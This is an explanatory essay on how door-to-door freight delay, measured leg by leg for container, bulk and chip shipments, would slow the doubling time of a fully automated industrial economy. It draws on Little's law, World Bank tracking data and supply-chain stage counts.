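# Freight transit times and the growth rate of automated industry

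## What is freight delay, and why would it matter to machines that build machines?

Freight delay is the time goods take to get from supplier to buyer, including time spent waiting. In ordinary trade it raises costs, because importers order early, hold extra stock and pay interest on it. It could matter much more in a possible future economy where robots and artificial intelligence (AI) do all the work of building more robots and factories. Several researchers estimate that the stock of machines in such an economy could double in about a year. A container can easily spend more than a month between two ports, and the parts of a single machine may make several such journeys, one after the other.

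### An actuator on its way to Georgia

An actuator is the drive unit that turns a controller's signals into movement at a robot's joint. Actuators account for an estimated 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid robot's parts, according to 함 (2026), in *2028년 미국 공장에 투입되는 아틀라스... 현대모비스가 ‘움직임’ 책임진다*. Hyundai Mobis, a Korean car parts maker, planned to start producing prototype actuators for Atlas, the humanoid robot of the American company Boston Dynamics, in November 2026 at its research center in Uiwang, near Seoul. Hyundai plans to use Atlas at its car plant in the US state of Georgia from 2028.

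Suppose one of these actuators travels from a factory near Seoul to a robot factory in Georgia. A truck takes it to the port, where its container waits in a yard until the ship is ready. After the ship crosses the Pacific, the container waits again for a crane, for customs and for a truck or train. It may wait once more in a warehouse near the factory.

*Transit time* is the time goods spend moving between two places, such as hours on the road or weeks at sea. *Dwell time* is the time they spend in the yard, at customs and in the warehouse. Freight delay is the sum of the two, from door to door. *Lead time* runs from the placing of an order to the arrival of the goods, so it also includes queueing and manufacture. It can be much longer than freight delay. Hyundai Mobis had secured its order by October 2026 and expected to begin supply in 2028, a lead time of more than a year. The voyage would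 take a few weeks of that, so a faster ship would hardly bring the first delivery forward. Much of the remaining time is for testing, because the product is new, and a repeat order should be faster.

Published figures do not always match these definitions. The World Bank (2023) found that an average of 44 days pass between a container's entry into the exporting country's port and its exit from the destination port, with a standard deviation of 10.5 days. That span is longer than transit time because it includes waiting in both ports, but shorter than freight delay because it excludes the inland legs. The Bank put it at 60 percent of the time it takes to trade goods internationally, which implies a total of about 73 days. The average covers all potential trade routes, including obscure ones, so a well-served route such as Korea to the United States may be quicker. *Logistics Performance Indicators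 (LPI) 2.0* (Wiederer, Ulybina and Herrera Dappe, 2026) describes the Bank's newer indicators, which use shipment and vessel tracking instead of surveys and report import dwell times and delivery times separately.

The actuator is a fairly typical case. Boston Dynamics has reportedly ordered parts for 10,000 Atlas robots, and Korean firms will supply many of the main ones apart from Nvidia's computing chips, according to 권 (2026), *머리부터 관절까지···현대차그룹 아틀라스, 韓 부품사 시계 돈다*. Two other American humanoid makers, Tesla and Figure, rely largely on Chinese suppliers for many core components, including actuators, joints and ball screws, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tesla can't make Optimus robot US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say*, though the volumes were still small because the companies were still developing their products.

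### Machines that build machines

If the finished robot goes to work in a factory that makes actuators, motors, or the machine tools that cut their gears, the weeks at sea become part of the time that machines take to reproduce. The *replication cycle* is the full sequence of steps by which a stock of machines and factories produces an equal new stock. The steps are mining and smelting, making parts, assembling them, installing the new machines, and starting them up, with freight between many of them. Machines can complete this cycle collectively, without any single robot copying itself. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect reproduction to require a whole array of machines in a set of factories, each making parts for other machines.

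They use the term *industrial explosion* for the rapid growth of physical production that could follow once robots and AI can do all of this work. This growth is usually measured by the *doubling time*, the time it takes the stock of productive capital to double. At a continuous growth rate g, the doubling time is 0.693/g, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Capital that grows 3 percent a year doubles every 23 years, while at 69 percent it doubles every year.

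Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. Both methods assume today's physical technology, run by cheap, abundant AI.

One way is to ask how fast existing physical capital makes more physical capital. Dividing the value of a factory's capital by the value the factory adds in a year gives the number of years it needs to produce its own worth. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives about two years (the note prints billions, but the ratio is the same). Davidson and Hadshar treat construction time as a small factor, though complex factories often take more than a year to build. The calculation also ignores human labor, very roughly half of the cost, but they think round-the-clock operation would more than make up for that. They also suppose that AI direction could make the same equipment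 productive enough to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. They end at roughly a year or less. The two-year starting point is a little slow because it leaves out compounding. If every new machine went to work immediately, the same ratio would mean growth of 48 percent a year and a doubling in 1.4 years, before any allowance for wear.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its construction cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so if it costs $100,000 to make, it earns that back in five months. Davidson and Hadshar consider this too simple. The present cost of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the robots are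 to double in one year, a matching set of factories must be built within that year, so that part of the cost rises tenfold. Building quickly also costs more. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, but the saving on human cognitive labor, which might be half of the construction cost, brings it back to about a year or less. They put less weight on this method than on the other.

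In the main text, they therefore estimate that the first doublings would take around a year, but their discussion of the real world in the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years, rather than months or decades". They call the piece a rough research note. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years. They also expect later doublings to speed up, perhaps eventually to days or weeks. Neither method has a separate term for the time parts spend in freight.

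In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gets a similar answer from much finer data. He starts with the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other. He adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then solves for the *Von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. With the cost of robots and computers included, the rate is 56 percent a year at present factory hours, a doubling in 1.2 years. If plants ran day and night, as in a wartime emergency, it would be 79 percent, a doubling in about ten and a half months.

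In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes full automation, production methods fixed as of 2017, no foreign trade and no consumption. The last assumption matters a lot. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. Excluding foreign trade also excludes ocean crossings, but Binder makes a general allowance for delivery and construction lags and still finds a doubling in well under two years.

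All of these estimates are for full automation, which nobody has yet. Binder says the factories and machines it would take do not yet exist. Hyundai has opened a center at the Georgia plant to train and test Atlas, and it plans to use about 25,000 of the robots across its Hyundai and Kia lines over the next few years (Lee 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). The first robots will sort parts into the right order for the line, and Hyundai expects them to start assembling parts in 2030.

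### Delay is not throughput

Once shipments start arriving, a supply line with a 40-day delay delivers as much per day as one with a 4-day delay. Suppose the robot factory in Georgia uses 1,000 actuators a day and freight takes 40 days. Nothing arrives for the first 40 days after the supplier starts shipping. After that, 1,000 actuators arrive every day, just as they would if the supplier were across the street. If each robot needs, say, 40 actuators, the factory builds 25 robots a day, or about 9,000 a year.

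What the delay does change is the number of actuators that are on the way. With 1,000 leaving each day and each taking 40 days, 40,000 are always somewhere between the two factories. This is an instance of Little's law, a theorem about queues that bears the name of John Little of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its usual form is L = λW: the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which items arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there. For freight it reads:

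stock in transit = flow of goods × freight delay

The law holds for any system that items enter and leave. In *Little's Law*, Little and Graves (2008) apply it to a chip factory that starts 1,000 silicon wafers a day and has an average of 45,000 on the premises, so the average wafer takes 45 days to get through.

The proof is short. If we count the actuators in transit every evening over a long stretch of days and add up the counts, we get a total in actuator-days. Dividing this total by the number of days gives the average stock in transit, and dividing it by the number of actuators shipped gives the average delay. The average stock divided by the average delay is therefore the number of actuators shipped per day, which is the flow. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the same total measures both stock and delay because, physically, an item in a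 queue is also waiting.

For systems that are never empty, Little and Graves add the condition that the stock should be about the same size at the end of the period as at the beginning. Steady growth breaks that condition, but only slightly at the rates in question. If shipments double every year and the delay is 40 days, the stock in transit comes to 38.5 days' worth of current shipments instead of 40.

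Little points out that if the flow is fixed, the only way to reduce the stock is to reduce the wait. If the freight delay in the example falls to 20 days, the stock in transit drops from 40,000 actuators to 20,000. The other 20,000 arrive in Georgia as a one-time bonus, enough for 500 extra robots, and deliveries then return to 1,000 a day. Freight delay is harmful because it ties up finished machines and parts that could otherwise be producing.

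Freight delay matters more when the flow of new machines is large relative to the stock already in service. Suppose machines don't wear out and each new one makes a single 40-day journey. In an economy that grows by 3 percent a year, the machines in transit at any moment equal about 0.3 percent of those in service. In an economy that doubles every year, they equal about 8 percent.

### A floor under growth, or a nearly harmless wait?

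Two opposed intuitions follow from all this, and both have something to them.

The pessimistic view starts from the tiers of a supply chain, in which a final assembler has suppliers, those suppliers have their own suppliers, and so on. Refined metal goes by sea to a magnet maker, magnets to a motor maker, motors to an actuator maker, actuators to a robot maker, and the robot to its place of work. Five consecutive journeys of 40 days take 200 days, not counting casting, machining or assembly. The robot cannot build anything until it arrives. Adding ships would move more goods but would not deliver any of them sooner. On this view, doubling automated industry every year looks barely feasible and doubling it every month looks absurd, because the weeks at sea set a minimum doubling time that smarter factories cannot remove.

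An optimist might expect freight delay to matter little because supply lines are already full. Factories with suppliers an ocean away have run for decades without stopping for a month between shipments, because a planner who knows that parts take 40 days orders them 40 days early. On this view, the economy bears the main cost once, when it fills the line, and afterwards the delay costs little more than the interest on the goods at sea.

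An economy of constant size has to fill its supply lines only once. If output doubles every year and freight takes 40 days, the goods arriving today were shipped when output was about 7 percent lower. The stock in transit also has to double every year, so part of each year's new production goes into filling the supply lines further.

Even if the metal in a finished robot has spent 200 days in freight, the stock of machines can double faster than that, because factories go on shipping while earlier shipments are still at sea. Pessimists overlook this when they treat the minimum age of the metal as a minimum doubling time. If factories shipped ten times their own worth in new machines every 200 days, the stock would settle into doubling about every 80 days, even with a 200-day wait before each new machine started work. Today's factories are nowhere near that productive. Nor does every part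 of a robot make all five journeys, since the value that the last assembler adds travels only once. Freight delay therefore slows growth but does not set a minimum doubling time. The size of the slowdown depends on how many days the typical dollar of machinery spends in freight, relative to the time in which the whole stock would otherwise double.

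## How long does freight take today, leg by leg?

A container usually takes three to seven weeks to get from a factory near Shanghai to one in the United States through the port of Los Angeles or Long Beach, and five to nine weeks to get to one in northern Europe through the Suez Canal. The container is on a moving ship for about half of that time. For the rest, it is on a truck or train, in a port yard, at customs, or aboard a stationary ship.

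Most traded machine parts travel in containers, which carry around 46 percent of world goods trade by value, according to the World Bank's *Why smarter logistics are essential for trade growth and jobs*. Ore and very large machines travel on other ships, which run on different timetables. The table gives a range in days for each leg of a container's journey on a direct service in ordinary conditions.

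| Leg | Shanghai to the US via Los Angeles or Long Beach | Shanghai to northern Europe via Suez |
|---|---|---|
| Haul to the port | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Waiting in the export port, and loading | 3–6 | 3–6 |
| Sailing | 13–17 | 24–31 |
| Stops at other ports on the way | 0–3 | 3–8 |
| Waiting for a berth, and unloading | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| Customs, and waiting in the import port | 3–7 | 3–10 |
| Haul to the buyer | 1–7 | 1–3 |
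| Door to door | 22–47 | 36–64 |

The sailing times follow from distance and speed. The port times are estimates that rely on tracking data from 2022 to 2026, and the inland times are rougher estimates. Few containers are fast on every leg or slow on every leg, so most should arrive well within the total range. The middle of that range is about 35 days to the United States and 50 to Europe.

### From the factory to the ship

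The exporter orders an empty container, fills it and sends it to the port. The World Bank's newer indicators time this leg from the dispatch of the empty container until the shipping line takes charge of the full one, according to the bank's *Methodology*. In the 2024 data it took 0.8 days in Oman, 3.1 in the Philippines and 51.7 in Equatorial Guinea, according to *World Bank launches logistics performance evaluation tool*, an article on the Philippine shipping news site PortCalls. These figures include the empty container's trip out and the time it takes to fill, so the haul to the port is shorter. No global dataset tracks trucks and freight trains. One to three days is a reasonable guess for a factory within a few hundred kilometers of the port, and a factory deep inland would need longer.

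The container then has to wait for its ship. Shipping lines and terminals typically stop accepting containers 48 hours before departure, according to the World Bank's *Connecting to Compete 2023* (2023), the source of the 44-day average. Most exporters allow more time, because a container that misses its ship has to wait for the next one, which on many routes sails a week later. They allow the most where roads are unreliable or sailings are rare. In 2024 the wait, including loading, took 5.5 days in the Philippines and 45.4 days in Guinea-Bissau, the slowest country.

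### The crossing

The average ton of seaborne cargo travelled 5,245 nautical miles in 2024, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025*, the United Nations trade body's yearly survey of shipping. A ship takes 15.6 days to cover that distance at 14 knots (nautical miles per hour) and about 12 days at 18 knots.

This average covers all cargo, including oil and ore. UNCTAD counted 66,781 billion ton-miles and 12,720 million tons in 2024, and dividing the first by the second gives the same distance to within a few miles. The average hardly changed in 2025, when it was 5,262 nautical miles according to the research firm Clarksons (Onat, 2026).

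Some routes are much longer. Shanghai to Los Angeles is roughly 5,700 nautical miles, which takes 17 days at 14 knots or 13 days at 18 knots. Shanghai to Rotterdam through Suez is roughly 10,500 nautical miles, which takes 31 days at 14 knots or 24 days at 18 knots.

The actuator can travel from Korea to Georgia by ship to California and then by rail, or by ship through the Panama Canal to Savannah. The canal voyage is about 9,500 nautical miles and takes 22 to 28 days. If the factory is near Savannah and the other legs are similar to those in the table, the canal route takes 31 to 54 days door to door, so the 40-day delay in the actuator example is realistic.

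A container ship also stops at several ports to collect cargo before it crosses the ocean, and at several more on the other side to deliver it. Containers already aboard wait through each stop, usually for a day or two. On a service from Asia to Europe, where a ship may stop in Southeast Asia and then at two or three European ports, these stops can easily add a week.

Many containers also change ships along the way, which is called transshipment. In the World Bank's 2022 data, 44 percent went from port to port without a transfer, 38 percent changed ships once, and 18 percent changed at least twice. PortCalls reports that in the newer data each transfer adds about 18 days to the sea leg.

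Waiting in the transfer port seems to explain only part of this extra time. Containers bound for the Philippines in 2024 made an average of 0.5 transfers and spent an average of 4.3 days in transfer ports. If the 4.3-day average includes containers that came direct, each transfer meant about nine days of waiting. The other nine days may come from the detour to the hub and the slower ship onward, or may arise because places without direct services tend to be remote. The table leaves out transshipment because large ports in China, Korea, the United States and northern Europe have direct services. A part that starts or ends its journey at a smaller port would normally take two or three weeks longer.

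### A ship's time in port and a container's

Statistics on time in port can mislead because many of them measure the ship's stay rather than the cargo's. Ships are expensive to run and earn nothing while docked, so their owners want them to leave quickly. According to UNCTAD, the median port stay for container ships was 0.8 days in 2024. That figure covers all calls, including those by small ships that exchange a few hundred containers.

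Large ocean-going ships take longer. In February 2026 they spent an average of 1.66 days in the main Chinese ports, 2.35 in New York, 2.55 in Rotterdam, 3.01 in Hamburg and 4.51 in Long Beach, according to the Shanghai Shipping Exchange's *In February 2026, the average berthing time of ocean-going international container ships* (2026). These times run from when a ship reaches the anchorage to when it leaves the berth. China's Spring Festival fell in that month but made little difference, since the average for the Chinese ports in December 2025 was 1.61 days.

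Much of the gap between ports comes from crane speed. In UNCTAD's survey, the largest calls, those with more than 6,000 container moves, averaged 0.4 minutes per move in China and 0.8 in the United States, with several cranes working at once. At those rates, 6,000 moves take 40 hours in China and 80 in the United States. A container bound for Long Beach may come off the ship at any point during the call.

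Once a container is off the ship, it usually stays in port longer than the ship does. In the World Bank's 2022 tracking data, ships spent an average of 2.1 days in American ports, while import containers stayed for 7. In Germany, ships spent 1.7 days and containers 10. The container has to wait for customs, for a truck or train, and sometimes for its owner. Containers in India and Singapore stayed an average of only 3 days, and the World Bank suggests that some emerging economies have overtaken richer ones by investing more recently in ports and tracking systems. The American and German figures are probably high for a normal year, because the data come from the tail end of the congestion of 2021 and 2022, when trucks were scarce. Conditions in 2025 were not entirely normal either. S&P Global's *Container Port Performance Index 2025 Reveals Ports' Pivotal Role in Supply Chain* (2026) describes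 port efficiency as still under pressure from conflict, extreme weather and disrupted shipping networks.

Some of this dwell time is voluntary. In some African countries, importers leave containers in the port because storage there is cheaper than in a warehouse. An owner who badly needed the machine inside would collect it sooner, so today's averages may somewhat overstate the unavoidable delay in a fast-growing machine economy.

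### Customs

Customs is hard to time separately because the usual measure covers a container's whole stay in the port of arrival. On that measure, the fastest countries clear imports in less than three days and the slowest take more than 21. In 2024, times ranged from 1.4 days in Gibraltar to 52.5 days in Sudan, during its civil war. The Philippines took 6.6 days.

Air cargo gives a better idea of how much time the border itself adds. The World Bank measures the time from when goods are ready for collection at an airport to when they have cleared customs and left. Singapore averaged 0.3 days in 2024, or about seven hours for customs and collection together. The Philippines averaged 2.6 days, and Algeria, the slowest, averaged 12.1. Customs offices may treat sea freight differently, but these numbers suggest that clearing an efficient border takes hours, and that most of a container's stay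 in a good port has other causes.

In countries where imports clear slowly, the main cause of delay can lie outside customs. In Algeria in 2022, the largest part of the delay was the time banks took to approve a payment abroad, which importers needed before they could submit a declaration. In Tunisia, the main constraint was slow container handling. Elsewhere, the World Bank blames paper procedures, indiscriminate inspections and repeated checks of the same goods by different agencies.

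Freight for landlocked countries goes through another stage, between the seaport and an inland clearance facility. This stage tends to take more than a week for containers bound for Nepal and Mali, which also wait longer in the port beforehand than containers bound for the coastal country.

### What the World Bank's 44 days contain

According to the World Bank's *Connecting to Compete 2023*, containers spend just over 60 percent of the 44 days from port to port on ships, and the rest in ports of export, transshipment and import. The report's executive summary puts the share in transit at two-thirds. The press release announcing the report, *Resilience and reliability are crucial in the performance of logistics* (2023), instead describes the 44 days as only 60 percent of the full journey, which would make the total about 73 days. The press release evidently misstates the figure, and the 73-day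 total has no basis in the data.

Under the report's interpretation, a container spends 26 to 29 of the 44 days aboard ship and 15 to 18 in ports. The 44 days exclude the inland hauls. If those take two to ten days in total, as in the table, the full journey averages roughly 46 to 54 days.

Containers also spend time aboard ships that are not sailing. At 14 knots, the average haul of 5,245 nautical miles takes 15.6 days, or 35 percent of the 44 days. Of the remaining 28 or so, the container spends about 11 aboard ship, at anchor or in other ports along the route, and about 17 ashore. This breakdown is rough because the distance is for all cargo in 2024, while the times are for containers in 2022, and containers may travel farther than the average ton. Even so, doubling the ship's speed would save only about eight days.

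The average is based on 2.5 million container movements between May and October 2022. The data come from TradeLens, a data-sharing platform that covered about a fifth of the world's container shipping. The World Bank lists two possible biases. Supply chains were still recovering from the pandemic, which lengthened the times. But companies that use advanced tracking tend to be more efficient, so the data may understate delays elsewhere.

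The newer indicators by Wiederer and colleagues cover 172 economies in 2023 and 2024, but they report each leg country by country, and none of the 21 indicators replaces the 44-day average. We can still use them to check that average. Imports to the Philippines spent 17.7 days between loading at the port of origin and discharge, including any transshipment. Adding the Philippine averages for export and import dwell brings the total to about 30 days from port to port. We should expect this to be shorter than the world average because the Philippines is close to China, Japan and Korea.

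Journey times vary widely, with a standard deviation of 10.5 days and a long tail of very late containers. If they followed a bell curve, that standard deviation would mean that one container in six takes more than about 54 days. Most of the variation arises in the port of import, although containers spend most of the journey at sea. The World Bank's *Logistics Performance Indicators 2.0* (2025) shows a similar pattern in the later data, with the least predictable delays at ports, transshipment hubs and inland checkpoints.

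Variation in transit time slows a factory even when the average is acceptable. A robot missing one actuator cannot leave the assembly line, so the factory keeps spare parts in case a shipment is late. A reserve equal to two standard deviations of transit time would be 21 days of parts. The time parts spend in this reserve does not count as freight delay, but it ties up finished goods in the same way.

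### Around Africa and back to Suez

The Asia–Europe column in the table assumes that ships use the Suez Canal, which most container lines avoided for most of the past three years. They sailed around the Cape of Good Hope instead after Yemen's Houthi movement began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. In 2025 the tonnage passing through the canal was still about 70 percent below its 2023 level.

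The detour around Africa added about 30 percent to voyage lengths, according to UNCTAD. On a voyage of 10,500 nautical miles, that is about 3,150 more, or seven to nine days at 14 to 18 knots. Ship & Bunker's *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal* puts the difference at around two weeks of sailing. Both figures could be right, because the detour adds more distance for Mediterranean ports, which are close to the canal but at the far end of the route around Africa. Adding seven to 14 days raises the door-to-door range for Asia–Europe freight from 36–64 days to 43–78.

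Trade continued despite this, and container volumes from East Asia to Europe rose by 10 percent in 2024. The longer voyages raised global demand for container shipping, measured as containers multiplied by distance, by an estimated 11 percent. Trans-Pacific routes did not have to change, though they draw on the same fleet.

Most shipping lines had gradually returned to the Red Sea by the autumn of 2026. Between September 15 and October 15, services through the Red Sea accounted for 63 percent of container capacity between the Far East and Europe, or 5.5 million of 8.7 million TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units), according to figures from the shipping analysts Alphaliner published in Ship & Bunker. CMA CGM had never entirely left, and Maersk, MSC and COSCO had returned. Of the ten largest lines, only Evergreen and ZIM had yet to go back, although some others were still preparing to.

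By then, 37 percent of capacity was still going around Africa, so the detour added only about three to five days to the average Asia–Europe voyage. That average should keep falling, because Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd planned to move three more of their main services back to Suez between December 4, 2026 and January 14, 2027 (Schuler, 2026, *Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd Expand Suez Canal Return With Three More Gemini Services*). Both companies made the move conditional on stability in the Red Sea, where a naval frigate had recently shot down a drone that threatened a large CMA CGM ship. The one or two weeks that the detour adds to a diverted voyage could therefore return at short notice.

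### Ore and oversized machines

Bulk ore skips most of the stages in the table. A railway carries it from the mine to a stockpile at the port, a conveyor pours it into the hold, and the ship generally sails straight to one destination. Loading and unloading take longer than for containers. UNCTAD gives a median port stay of 2.7 days for dry bulk carriers in 2024. These ships also sail more slowly than container ships.

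At 12 knots, a ship carrying iron ore takes about 12 or 13 days to cover the roughly 3,600 nautical miles from Port Hedland in Western Australia to Qingdao in northern China. The voyage from Tubarão in Brazil is about 11,000 nautical miles and takes 38 days. Typical port stays at each end bring the totals to roughly 18 and 44 days. The ore can also spend weeks in stockpiles, which mines, ports and steelworks keep so that a late ship or train does not stop them. The World Bank's tracking data exclude bulk shipping, so there is no measured door-to-door average for ore to compare with the 44-day average for containers.

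Large presses, transformers and the biggest machine tools do not fit in a container. If they are only slightly too wide or tall, they can travel on an open platform aboard a container ship. Otherwise they go as breakbulk, cargo that cranes lift aboard piece by piece. Dry breakbulk carriers have a median port stay of 0.9 days, about the same as container ships, but many of them carry steel or timber, so we can't infer much about heavy machinery from that figure.

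An oversized machine is likely to wait longest on land. Ships with strong enough cranes may not sail on a weekly schedule, and a wide load needs a road permit, a surveyed route and often an escort. The crossing from Shanghai to Los Angeles would still take about 17 days at 14 knots. One to three months from door to door seems a reasonable guess, but no public dataset tracks these shipments. A manufacturer can avoid some of the waiting by taking the machine apart and shipping it in ordinary containers, but then has to send people or robots to reassemble and recalibrate it.

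## How many journeys does it take to make a machine?

The rare earth metal in a robot's motors can make four sea journeys and spend about 100 days in freight before the robot starts work. Manufacturers add most of the robot's value in the later stages of production, so that value travels much less. Some parts of a factory, such as its concrete floor, hardly travel at all.

### A magnet's route from Australia to Georgia

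The Korean actuator on its way to Georgia contains an electric motor with permanent magnets. The strongest permanent magnets are made of an alloy of iron, boron and rare earth metals, mainly neodymium and praseodymium.

Lynas Rare Earths, an Australian company, mines ore at Mt Weld in Western Australia, concentrates it there and ships the concentrate to a plant at Gebeng in Malaysia. Some material first goes through a second Lynas plant at Kalgoorlie, also in Western Australia, according to Argus Media's *Australia's Lynas produces terbium oxide in Malaysia* (2025). At Gebeng, cracking and leaching bring the rare earths into solution, and solvent extraction then separates them from one another, according to Magnetics Magazine's *Lynas Separates Heavy Rare Earths in Malaysia, Points to Market Restructure*. The products are oxides, which another plant has to turn into metal. Lynas sells the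 oxides to customers in east Asia, the United States and Europe.

Companies further down the chain publish less about their routes. The table assumes that Japanese firms make the metal and the magnets, and that Korean firms make the motor and the actuator. The day counts are midpoints of rough ranges, based on sailing distances and ordinary port times.

| Stage | Place | Next leg | Crosses the sea? | Days, door to door |
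|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ore and concentrate | Mt Weld, Australia | Truck and ship to Malaysia | Yes | 22 |
| Separated oxide | Gebeng, Malaysia | Ship to Japan | Yes | 22 |
| Metal | Japan | Truck to the magnet maker | No | 1 |
| Magnet | Japan | Ship to Korea | Yes, a short crossing | 16 |
| Motor | Korea | Truck to the actuator maker | No | 1 |
| Actuator | Korea | Ship to Georgia via Panama | Yes | 42 |
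| Robot | Georgia | Truck to its place of work | No | 1 |

The total is about 105 days, and the ships are under way for only 34 to 44 of them. The crossing from Japan to Korea takes about a day, but an ordinary container has to wait in a port at each end. A ferry that carries trucks could cut this leg from 16 days to a few.

A Chinese chain can have the same seven stages with only one ocean crossing. China produced more than 91 percent of the world's refined rare earths in 2024, according to *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025), and Chinese firms also make magnets, motors and actuators. Five hauls of about two days each within China, followed by a 35-day journey to a robot factory in the United States, take about 45 days. Both routes use the same technology, so the other route takes 60 days longer only because of where its plants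 are.

### A chip for the same robot

Atlas also needs computing chips from Nvidia, which designs its chips and has most of the advanced ones made in Taiwan. A typical route starts with a blank silicon wafer from Japan. A Taiwanese plant prints the circuits, and another cuts up the wafer and packages the chips, often with memory from Korea. The finished chips go to a company that mounts them on circuit boards, which then go to the robot factory.

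Most of these international legs are by air. A finished wafer weighs little more than 100 grams and can be worth well over $10,000, so air freight adds little to its cost. Heavier goods at either end of the chain may go by sea. *Navigating the global semiconductor supply chain*, by the freight company Dimerco, describes how finished devices that contain chips are shipped by a combination of air and ocean. If each flight takes a few days from door to door, three or four flights add about two weeks.

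Chip production takes much longer. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives four to six months and more than 500 stages. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) counts more than 1,000 steps, around 300 inputs and as many as 16,000 suppliers for a large chip company. The two step counts probably differ because "step" has no standard definition.

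Both publications also say that making a chip involves about 70 border crossings. The European Parliamentary Research Service describes production as crossing borders 70 times, which suggests a single journey. CSIS, which attributes the estimate to the consulting firm Accenture, more plausibly applies it to all the chip's inputs combined. Seventy crossings in sequence, at three days each, would take 210 days, longer than the whole production process, so most of them must happen in parallel, as gases, chemicals and wafers from different countries converge on the same few plants.

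### The longest path to the first robot

Transit times add to the time it takes to make a machine only when the journeys happen one after another. If a robot needs 40 actuators and each spends 42 days on the way from Korea, their transit times total 1,680 days, but the robot factory waits only 42 days because the actuators can all travel in the same container.

The earliest date for the first robot depends on which sequence of steps leading to it takes longest, counting both manufacturing and freight time. Project planners call this sequence the critical path. Adding a tier of suppliers to this path delays the first robot, but adding a supplier that works in parallel delays it only if that supplier's part takes even longer.

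The part that spends the most time in freight may not be the last to arrive. If nobody holds stock and all the work starts on the same day, the chip needs four to six months of production and about two weeks of freight, or roughly 134 to 194 days. The magnet material needs 104 days of freight to reach the robot factory, plus processing time at each stage. If that processing takes less than a month in total, the chip arrives last, and faster ships would not get the first robot built any sooner. If it takes three months or more, the magnet probably arrives last. In practice, suppliers hold stocks of oxide, magnets and chips, so the wait is counted from the nearest stock rather than from the mine.

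Parallel journeys make a factory more vulnerable to late deliveries. If a robot needs 100 separate shipments, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of arriving on time, the chance that they all do is only 37 percent. At 95 percent each, the chance is less than 1 percent. A factory with many suppliers therefore needs either very reliable freight or plenty of spare parts.

Chip plants also depend on the magnet supply chain, because their automated equipment uses permanent-magnet motors. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has been looking for alternatives that use less rare earth from China, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Discusses Fab Motors That Avoid China-Sourced Rare Earths*. An existing plant can make the chip for the first robot, but doubling the number of robots every year would also require more chip plants, and the motors for those plants would have to make their own journeys first.

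### How economists count stages and borders

Economists usually measure supply chains with input-output tables, the kind of data Binder used. Fally (2012), in *Production Staging*, used the American tables to estimate how many plants a product passes through. For each product i, the number of stages N is:

Nᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ μᵢⱼNⱼ

Here μᵢⱼ is the value of input j that goes into a dollar of product i. A plant that buys no inputs has an N of 1. If a plant spends 60 cents of each dollar of output on parts, and the parts have an N of 2, its product has an N of 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2. Fally proves that N is also the average number of plants that a dollar of the product's value has gone through, including the plant that added it.

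The averages are surprisingly low. For the whole American economy, N was below 2 in every year of data from 1963 to 2002. For tradable goods other than petroleum, it fell from 2 to 1.6 over about 50 years. Cars had an N of 2.79 in 1992, and meat packing had the highest, at 3.49. More recently, chains seem to have grown longer worldwide. *Characterizing Global Value Chains*, by Wang, Wei and colleagues, found an increase between 2000 and 2014, with differences between countries and industries.

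The numbers are low partly because N measures only sequence. Fally borrows two terms from the economists Baldwin and Venables, a "snake" for a chain of plants in sequence and a "spider" for a plant with many direct suppliers. Splitting an order among 100 suppliers instead of 10 does not change N if the total cost of the parts stays the same. The numbers are also low because N gives little weight to cheap inputs, however many stages they have been through.

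*Upstreamness* measures the distance in the other direction, from a product to its final use. An industry that sells only to final users scores 1, and one that sells only to such industries scores 2. *Measuring the Upstreamness of Production and Trade Flows* (Antràs, Chor and colleagues, 2012) reports an average of 2.09 across 426 American industries. Cars scored 1.000, copper smelting 4.355 and petrochemicals 4.651, the highest. On Fally's equivalent measure, calculated from older tables, metal ores other than iron and copper were up to 7.17 stages from final demand.

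Scores for single industries may not be very reliable. Aroca, Dietzenbacher and colleagues argue in *Beyond Commodities and Industries* that the standard calculation mishandles the underlying tables. Investment also counts as final use in these tables, so a machine tool's chain ends when a factory buys it. The scores therefore include the journeys needed to make one generation of machines, but not those needed to make the equipment that built them.

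Few of these stages involve a border. *Counting borders in global value chains* (Muradov, 2016) estimates how many borders an exported product crosses on its way to the final user, including crossings as part of another product. The minimum is one, and the average across 40 countries was 1.30 in 2001 and 1.34 in 2010. In 2010, metal products had the highest average of any industry, at 1.59, and food products were near the bottom at 1.08. Four sea crossings, as in the magnet example, are therefore unusual when exports are weighted by value, but quite possible for a particular material.

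Counting companies gives a much larger number. *Mapping the realignment of global value chains* (Qiu, Shin and Zhang, 2023) used data on suppliers and customers to map a worldwide network of manufacturers and related firms, and measured the shortest chain of sales from each firm to every other firm it could reach. The average length rose from 9.67 steps in December 2021 to 10.03 in September 2023, and from 9.18 to 10.11 for chains from Chinese suppliers to American customers.

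A typical part does not necessarily make ten journeys, because every connected pair of firms counts equally, however little they sell each other, and most of the long chains probably carry very few goods. The increase between China and the United States may matter more. Qiu and colleagues think firms elsewhere in Asia have inserted themselves into these chains, and a part that stops at a factory in a third country may have to make a second sea journey.

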